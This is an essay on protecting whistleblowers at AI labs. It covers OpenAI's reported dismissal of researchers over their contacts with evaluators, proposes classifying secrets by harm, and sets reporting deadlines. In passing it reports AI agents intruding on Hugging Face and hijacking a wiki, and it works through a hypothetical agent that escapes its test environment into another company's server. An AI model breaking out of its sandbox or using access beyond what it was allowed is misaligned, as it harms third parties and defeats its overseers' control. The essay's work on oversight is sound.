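Suppose an engineer is her lab's contact for an evaluator that has six days to study an incident. On the third day, the evaluator asks how the lab separates its test machines from the internet, and she explains. Two weeks after the evaluator publishes its report, one of its researchers calls to ask whether the lab has fixed the weakness, and she says it hasn't.

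The second answer reveals less about the lab's systems and may matter more to public safety. The lab could still call it a leak because the audit was over, but she might reasonably have thought that answering follow-up questions was part of her job. If nobody wrote down when her authority ended, she and the lab can honestly disagree about when it did.

It's hard to avoid this problem by telling an employee to be careful with an auditor. An audit is useful partly because the auditor asks questions that the lab didn't expect. If the employee has to clear every answer with the managers whose work the auditor is examining, they can shape the findings. If she answers freely, she alone decides which secrets leave the company. An NSA employee who briefs the Intelligence Community Inspector General has an easier task, because the law gives that office direct access to records and she doesn't have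 to guess how much her managers would allow.

OpenAI has good reasons to enforce limits even on a well-meaning contact. METR also examines rival labs, including Anthropic, so an unguarded conversation could unintentionally pass one lab's methods to another. A description of OpenAI's infrastructure would also have been valuable to attackers while the company was still tracing its agents' intrusions.

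OpenAI was the subject of METR's audit and also decided whether its contact, Korbak, had been too open with METR. Removing him would be an effective way for a manager to limit what METR learned, but the dismissal would look the same from outside if he had seriously mishandled secrets. METR presumably knows what it received from Korbak, but it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals.

### Should the law protect sharing with private safety groups?

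Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at the research group LawAI and co-author of *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, as saying soon after the first reports that he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because he did not know what the researchers had shared or with whom. Bullock wrote that disclosure to an external AI safety organisation "is not protected by any law that I'm aware of" and that "it probably shouldn't be". He added that this did not make the dismissals right or acceptable.

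His post gave no reason for that view, but in an earlier article he and Arnold relied on a limited list of recipients to protect trade secrets. A private safety group might have excellent researchers but poor computer security, and any group can describe itself as working on AI safety. A public authority at least has legal duties and can be held to account for mishandling a secret.

Alex Turner, the former Google DeepMind researcher who testified to the New York City Council, takes the opposing view with Amber Scorah and Karl Koch in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). They argue that a lab under voluntary rules "shares only what it wants and hides the rest", and object that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so.

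Their best evidence is OpenAI's record of disclosing incidents. The company reported the Hugging Face intrusion only after Hugging Face announced a breach, and it said nothing for weeks about agents that hijacked a German-language wiki, until outside investigators found out. If a lab delays like this, the public may depend on staff willing to talk to outsiders.

Their account of the dismissals is less reliable. They write that OpenAI dismissed the three employees two days after signing the White House accord. That would be 1 October, which is the date of the Journal's report, but the exact day of the dismissals is unclear. OpenAI also says the misconduct went beyond sharing information with evaluators. A company's promise to give evaluators access does not by itself authorise each employee to decide what evaluators should see.

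The two positions are closer than they first appear. Bullock was discussing employees who choose a private recipient themselves, while Koch and his co-authors are most persuasive about an evaluator the lab has already let in. Protecting the first kind of disclosure would let any employee decide which outside groups should receive a lab's secrets. In the second case, the lab has already accepted the recipient, so the only dispute is over the extent of the employee's authority. A rule could protect honest mistakes about that authority without protecting disclosures to every private group.

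### Lawmakers and investigators

Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) takes its title from a remark that Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, made on the day of the first report. He also promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency. His remark was a suspicion, because nobody outside the company then knew what the researchers had shared.

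Representative Casar had already demanded information about the Hugging Face incident in August. According to a follow-up letter published by his office, OpenAI's response pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post and the assessments by METR and Redwood, among other material. If staff are afraid to speak openly to evaluators, lawmakers who rely on those assessments will learn less too.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 31 October, twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight exists. A letter from members of Congress can embarrass a company but can't force it to release its investigation or reinstate anyone.

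Two government investigations have more power, though neither is known to cover the dismissals. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving its models. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers' former colleagues would be safer going to Bonta than to an evaluator, because California law protects employees who give his office evidence of a suspected violation. But if the dispute is only about whether OpenAI treated three people fairly, his cybersecurity inquiry may not cover it.

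### Has the case silenced other staff?

The researchers wrote that communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They said staff now feared working in ways that had been integral to the job a week earlier. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

OpenAI's research leader denied this in the internal memo, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The researchers have an interest in showing that their dismissals did wider harm, and OpenAI in denying it. Former colleagues may well have told the three that they were afraid, but no published survey shows how many staff are afraid or have changed what they say.

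Later events do not clearly show what effect the dismissals had. In November more than two dozen sources described internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic to a reporter, so the dismissals did not stop everyone from talking. But those sources stayed anonymous, and open disagreement inside OpenAI could fall even as leaks rise.

OpenAI's silence about the details could frighten staff even if the dismissals were justified. An employee who knew that a colleague had sent an outsider a diagram of the company's network would know what to avoid. If she knows only that three people "violated clear policies", and one of them says that OpenAI objected to how he did his job, her safest response is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing personnel findings. But it could explain the rules to its staff without discussing the three people, and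 Wang's complaint of "vague rumors" inside the company suggests that any explanation it gave had not settled the matter.

### Evaluators at OpenAI since the dismissals

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or sharply limit what auditors could see. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on the scope of the work, discussions with employees, dispute resolution and publication periods.

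The second fear is harder to dismiss. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the company's internal tests for behaviours such as deception. Both projects are much longer than the six days of access in the Hugging Face inquiry, but neither provides the employee-level access that Altman had endorsed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than such access.

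Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but considered the pilot a retreat from Altman's pledge. He thought it plausible that the pilot met the White House accord. The two promises differ because a company can partner with an evaluator, as the accord requires, while showing it very little.

Apollo obtained the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to let it see something important, Apollo can say so, and the public would not have to rely on an employee to reveal the gap. But this right does not protect an OpenAI employee who answers a question that her managers later decide was outside the agreed scope.

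## Designing lab security that leaves safety reporting open

A lab can write its rules on secrecy and reporting before anyone has a complaint, when managers don't know whom the rules will embarrass. Eight rules would each close a gap that an earlier case exposed. Several protect employees but also limit what they may disclose.

### Sorting secrets by the harm they could do

The Transportation Security Administration dismissed Robert MacLean over a message that it formally designated as sensitive only months later. A lab should therefore classify information by the harm that disclosure would do, and a label should carry no weight until somebody has stated that harm in a sentence. "An attacker could use this diagram to reach the machines that store the weights" is a reason for secrecy, while "this would look bad before the release" isn't. Three classes would probably be enough:

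- Closed material does its harm as soon as someone copies it. Examples are model weights, training code, passwords and prompts that produce working attack code. It never belongs in a report.
- Controlled material would help an attacker, but an investigator may need it. A network diagram or the details of an unfixed flaw would go only to named recipients under agreed conditions.
- Reportable facts describe conduct, such as a skipped test, its date and who decided to skip it. Confidentiality should never block a safety report that contains only these.

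The lab should classify each paragraph of a document separately, because otherwise a single sensitive diagram could make a 12-page account of an accident unreportable. Some cases will still be doubtful. For example, thieves who learn that a model can write attack code may decide that it is worth stealing. Employees therefore need someone outside their own management who can answer a question about classification within a day.

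*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem between states. It treats whistleblowing staff as one of six largely independent ways to detect violations of AI agreements. A state worried about the security of its models would be unlikely to let its staff talk freely to foreign inspectors, so the paper proposes that both sides agree in advance on what a protected report may contain. A report could include a high-level description of the suspected violation and enough information to investigate it, but not digital copies of models, data or code, unless these passed through technology that lets inspectors test material without obtaining it. The two sides would also agree on which questions inspectors may ask, so that staff could tell their lab if inspectors pressed them for trade secrets.

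A lab and a regulator could sign the same kind of agreement. The ban on digital copies is easy to apply, since a file either changed hands or it didn't. But it would not stop someone from describing a data centre's defences aloud, so the lab would still need the harm classes. The ban is also awkward when the code is the evidence, as with a script that deletes failed test results. The employee could give the regulator the script's name and location, and the regulator could then demand the original. To expose tampering in the meantime, the lab's reporting channel could keep a sealed copy and record the file's hash, a short string computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits the file.

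### Naming recipients, and the case for a government office

OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed in 2026 disagreed about whether any settled policy covered what the researchers had shared with outsiders. A lab can prevent many such disputes by publishing a list of approved outside recipients, stating which classes of information each may receive and for what purpose. Recipients have to be able to keep secrets and act on complaints, and few bodies outside the labs can do both.

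The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written while California's SB 53 was still a bill, says the main decisions for lawmakers are whether to create a formal reporting process, whom and what to protect, and whether to ban contracts that waive the protection. For the reporting process, the institute recommends a hotline or a designated government office, ideally in an agency experienced in handling sensitive information about AI security. Federal laws for railway and road transport workers already direct agencies to set up channels for reporting security problems.

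The institute favours the "substantial and specific danger" standard. It also wants the law to cover contractors and the outsiders who test or audit models, since they are well placed to notice new risks. SB 53 as enacted still has a gap. One of the institute's examples, a model that gives terrorists expert guidance on conventional explosives, does not fit any of the Act's listed kinds of catastrophic risk.

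The institute prefers the wording of a securities law under which no agreement of any kind can waive an employee's rights. A ban on company "policies" against whistleblowing might not cover a nondisclosure agreement that an employee signs individually.

In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comments sent to the experts advising the state, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue that a secure office for receiving reports would reduce the risk of a report leaking a lab's trade secrets to competitors. Employees would have more reason to think that somebody would use their information, and the state could respond faster to a danger it had not foreseen. Bullock and Arnold also warn against protecting only reports of broken company policies, because labs would then have a reason to write weak policies.

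The case for an office that receives safety reports depends on its competence. Bullock and Arnold expected that, by default, the state would have no clear chain of command for handling these reports. California has since made its Attorney General responsible for receiving them, but set no deadline for responding.

### Instructions and deadlines

The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard was delayed for 241 days because it needed security instructions that only she could give. A lab should write its handling instructions before any complaint exists. They should specify which room or system to use for each class of information, who may be present, and whom to ask with questions. If the instructions do not cover an employee's case, the employee should be free to follow the strictest of them without waiting for permission.

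Routine visits can also hide who is reporting. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant staff regularly visit a building that the inspectors control, with every visit lasting the same time. A lab with 20 people on a restricted project could send each of them to its reporting office for half an hour every quarter. This would take ten working hours a quarter, and a manager could not tell from the calendar who had complained. The visits would give less protection if only one of the 20 knew the reported fact.

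Officials accused in a complaint, or working for the person accused, have stopped it by disputing a definition or by not replying. A deadline should therefore run whether or not they cooperate. One workable timetable starts when the employee submits her report:

- By day 14, someone whom the report does not accuse decides whether it appears credible.
- By day 21, the report goes to a committee of the board with that decision attached, even if the decision was no.
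- If the employee has no written answer by day 45, she may take the reportable facts to any outside recipient on the lab's list.

If a lab sent rejected reports to its board, members would have to spend some time reading them, but whoever screens reports could no longer quietly end a case. Internal review should not delay a report to a government agency, since California law already lets employees report violations to an agency without telling the lab first.

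### Leak investigators and loss of access

In 2014 CIA security staff found whistleblowers' emails during routine monitoring and wrote a report about them for their managers. To keep leak investigators out of reporting channels, a lab should give them and the reporting team separate systems and bosses, with the reporting team answering to the board committee. If monitoring software captures a message to the reporting team, the analyst should stop reading and pass it to an outside lawyer. The lawyer could give investigators a record of copied files without giving them the text of the report. Investigators should not treat an earlier complaint as a sign that someone is the leaker.

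A lab can retaliate against an employee by closing her accounts, just as a government agency can by revoking a clearance. If she loses any access within a year of making a safety report, the lab should therefore treat the loss as possible reprisal until someone outside her management has checked the reason. The lab could still cut access immediately, but it would have to give her a written reason within a few days and, within 30 days, either restore her access or make a specific allegation.

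Pay and vesting should continue in the meantime. For the researcher whose $1.2 million in shares vests over four years, six months without vesting would cost $150,000 before anyone had proved anything against them. A dishonest employee could file a report just to get this extra check, but it would only review the lab's decision, so he would not keep his access while it took place.

Revealing a whistleblower's name can harm them as much as closing their accounts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would make unauthorised disclosure of their identity a violation in its own right. A lab could make it a disciplinary offence.

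### Written authority for evaluators' contacts

Tomek Korbak says that OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. According to the researchers' letter, which ABC News quoted, his colleague Mikita Balesni was doing "cross-company work" on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI monitorable; such work requires talking to outsiders.

Before an evaluator arrives, the lab should give each contact a page or two listing the open and closed topics, the date the contact's authority ends, and whether it extends to follow-up questions. The document should also name someone who can settle doubtful questions within a day and who does not manage the work being evaluated. The lab should correct a contact who makes an honest mistake about these limits and reserve dismissal for deliberate breaches.

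Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. The paper also lists employee self-censorship as an obstacle to a good review, and clear written limits should reduce it.

Transluce's published terms for its work inside OpenAI show that a lab can put in writing what an outside evaluator may and may not do. Transluce may request more access during the project, OpenAI decides, and Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which will also receive the full findings. OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. These terms let Transluce object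 when OpenAI limits its access, but they do not cover what an OpenAI employee may tell Transluce's staff.

### A last resort

Thomas Drake helped auditors whose report supported many of his allegations, but the report stayed secret for years. A lab should therefore define when an employee may go to the press. The Right to Warn letter asked for such a right after other processes had failed, without defining failure. A lab could define it as any of these situations:

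- Neither the lab nor a regulator has given her a written answer by its deadline.
- One of them has confirmed a serious danger, and the danger continues.
- The danger is so close that waiting for an answer would defeat the purpose of reporting it.

The employee could then disclose only the reportable facts. A lab might accept this because such a disclosure contains little that would help a thief, and because employees who are allowed to go public as a last resort have less reason to send a reporter a whole file anonymously. This argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it at an AI lab. If a regulator investigates and finds no danger, the employee would have no right to publish the facts. This limit could silence someone who is right, but without a limit like it, anyone who disagreed with the regulator's finding could go public.

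### Evidence from 30 whistleblowers

Rules like these help only if employees use them, and there is little evidence about what makes people report. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from Wikipedia's and the Government Accountability Project's lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, Beri and Baker filled in 58 fields, including the person's position, the wrongdoing, the first and last recipients of the disclosure, the motives and any retaliation. They recorded a fact as unknown if the sources were unclear, so many of their results are ranges.

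At least 90% of the 30 whistleblowers were employees of the organisation they reported, and at least 87% seemed to have some moral motive. At least a third also had a grudge. Half first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Seventeen suffered retaliation, and three more may have. Only four sought anonymity. Between 40% and 83% had doubted that anyone would act on their report.

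Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office and the law behind it:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of any fine that results from their report.
2. Set fines high enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law.
3. Forbid employers to retaliate, and ideally enforce the ban proactively.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous reports through a lawyer or an online platform.
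6. Use strong cybersecurity to protect whistleblowers' identities.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust, for example with endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to report.

The sample cannot show how common any of these experiences are, because it consists of famous cases in which somebody did report. It leaves out employees who stayed silent and most problems that a manager fixed after one conversation. This probably exaggerates the shift towards outside recipients, although Beri and Baker cite a separate study that found the same pattern. The sample is also small. Even if it were a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases out of 30 would be consistent with a true retaliation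 rate from about 39% to 73%. It also includes Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, so it mixes leaks with protected disclosures.

The doubt about whether anyone would act is the most useful finding for a lab, because deadlines and written answers address it directly. The case for rewards is harder to apply to labs. Beri and Baker cite experiments in which payment made people more likely to report, and they suggest paying more than the 10% to 30% of a fine that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offers. At 30%, a researcher who stood to lose $750,000 in unvested shares would need a fine of at least $2.5 million to break even, and a danger that breaks no law produces no fine.

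### An agent escape in a file full of secrets

An engineer who maintains a lab's training software opens a 12-page incident file on 1 February 2027 while tracing a fault. It describes how an AI agent left its test environment in January, entered another company's server and ran there for nine hours before staff stopped it. According to a note at the end, a director decided to tell nobody outside the lab. The file also contains a diagram of the lab's network, details of the flaw that let the agent out, and a working password.

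She writes one page instead of copying the file. She includes the date and length of the escape, the agent's entry into another company's server, the director's decision and the file's reference number. The table applies the design to each piece of information. Reasonable people disagree about the cells marked "contested".

| Information | Manager | Board committee | Regulator | External evaluator | Press |
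|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The escape, its date and its length | In full | In full | In writing | In writing if the evaluator's agreement covers incidents. Otherwise contested | Contested. Last resort only |
| The decision to tell nobody, and who made it | In full, to a manager who took no part | In full | In writing | Contested | Contested. Last resort only, without names |
| The other company's name | In full | In full | In writing | In writing if the agreement covers incidents | No, until the company knows |
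| The flaw that let the agent out | In full, on the lab's systems | Summary | Summary, with details in a secure room | On the lab's premises, if the agreement covers it | No, until engineers fix it |
| The network diagram | File reference | File reference | File reference. Contested whether she may send a copy | On the lab's premises, if the agreement covers it | No |
| The password | Only a request that security staff cancel it | No | No | No | No |

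The law may let her share the diagram in ways the design does not. If she suspects a violation, federal trade secret immunity would probably cover her for giving the diagram to an official in confidence. The lab has a good reason to prefer a file reference, because the regulator can then inspect the diagram without storing it. But the lab should not punish an employee who sent the diagram through the regulator's secure system.

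People who otherwise agree are split on the evaluator cells. The design would let the engineer tell an evaluator about an incident if the lab has already given that evaluator access to study incidents, although American whistleblower law would not protect the engineer for doing so. Evaluators would have a weaker claim to know who made the decision, unless their agreement covers how the lab responds to incidents. People also disagree about the press cells, because revealing even the fact of an escape could harm the lab, but some would say the public should learn of it at once.

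Under the timetable, the engineer gets a credibility decision by 15 February, and her page goes to the board committee by 22 February. If nobody has answered by 18 March, she can go to the outside list. She can go to a state agency on the first day. If SB 53 required the lab to report the escape, the lab's failure to report it was a violation, and California's general whistleblower law would protect her even though safety is not part of her job.

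The table has no column for the company whose server the agent entered, although that company may need the information most urgently. California's whistleblower law would not protect the engineer for warning the company directly. The lab's rules could instead require the board committee to notify any outside victim within two days of receiving a credible report.

### Objections

A researcher about to join a competitor could copy the training code, file a safety report and claim that the code was evidence. The Institute for Law & AI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, companies could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring employees who had access to them. Excluding models, data and code from reports would prevent most of this abuse. Since no report needs a copy of the code, the lab can punish the copying without judging anyone's motive. A harder case is a thief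 who learns that he is under investigation and then files a report so that his dismissal looks like reprisal. The reviewer would have to check which came first. If the investigation did, and the evidence of copying is sound, the report should not protect him from dismissal.

Any open channel will receive false and trivial reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people. Beri and Baker cite criticism that only 30 to 50 staff sift these tips. With 40 staff, that is more than 600 tips each per year. An AI office would serve a much smaller workforce. Baker and colleagues counted 1,254 named contributors to Google DeepMind's Gemini, and if one in 20 of them reported something each year, they would send the office about 63 reports. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do most harm when they succeed, since a company that expects fines whether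 or not it complies has less reason to comply. Baker and colleagues suggest rewarding only allegations that someone can confirm independently.

An office that held several labs' secrets would attract spies. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Their safeguards for outside reviewers would also suit a government office. These include logging every file a reviewer opens, dividing duties among reviewers, showing documents in supervised rooms and vetting reviewers much as the lab vets new staff.

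The office would be safer still if it mostly held reportable facts and file references, and inspected the rest at the lab. A foreign intelligence service would still want its list of unhappy employees with access to valuable secrets. The office should store those names separately from the reports and let lawyers file reports without naming their clients.

A regulator may also be slow, or too close to the companies it oversees. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the industry might worry less about trade secrets if the official channel were the only protected one. Applying that limit to all reports would be a mistake, because whoever controlled the office could bury any complaint. Presidents have dismissed inspectors general, and a future government could put a friend of the labs in charge. The better compromise is to let whistleblowers take reportable facts, which are of little use to a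 thief, to several recipients, and send controlled details to one secure office. Then an official who ignored a report could not keep other authorities from learning about it.

Automation may weaken the whole approach because, as Baker and colleagues warn, fewer people will be in a position to notice a violation as AI takes over engineering work. They suggest that developers could train the AIs doing this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. People could remove that training, but they would then be potential witnesses themselves.

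### What a lab can do alone

A lab could adopt most of the design next month. Law matters mainly for binding other parties or preventing the lab from reversing its own commitments later.

| Rule | What a lab can do alone | What needs a law |
|---|---|---|
| Classify by harm | All of it, inside the lab | Stopping a company's label from removing legal protection |
| Name outside recipients | Publish the list and promise not to punish reports to them | Protection that a court must enforce |
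| Write handling instructions early | Write its own | Making regulators write theirs |
| Run a deadline the accused cannot stop | Run one inside the lab | A deadline for regulators |
| Separate leak investigators from reporting | All of it | Outside checks that the lab has done so |
| Treat loss of access as possible reprisal | Review each case and keep shares vesting | Fast court orders, which SB 53 offers only to some staff |
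| Put evaluator contacts' authority in writing | All of it, with the evaluator's agreement | Protection for contacts who make honest mistakes |
| Define a last resort | Promise not to dismiss or sue | Protection from prosecution |

A government office would need legislation and money, but could perhaps be set up quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whistleblower programmes for AI treaties and rates them as highly feasible within a year. These programmes would include asylum, which only a government can grant, for people who report violations.

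Executives can withdraw an internal policy at any time, including when an employee reports them. A lab that wants its staff to rely on the policy could write it into employment contracts, so that a dismissed employee could sue for breach. But a contract cannot extend the federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets to cover reports of dangers that break no law. Even if the lab promised not to sue over such reports, the promise would not bind prosecutors.
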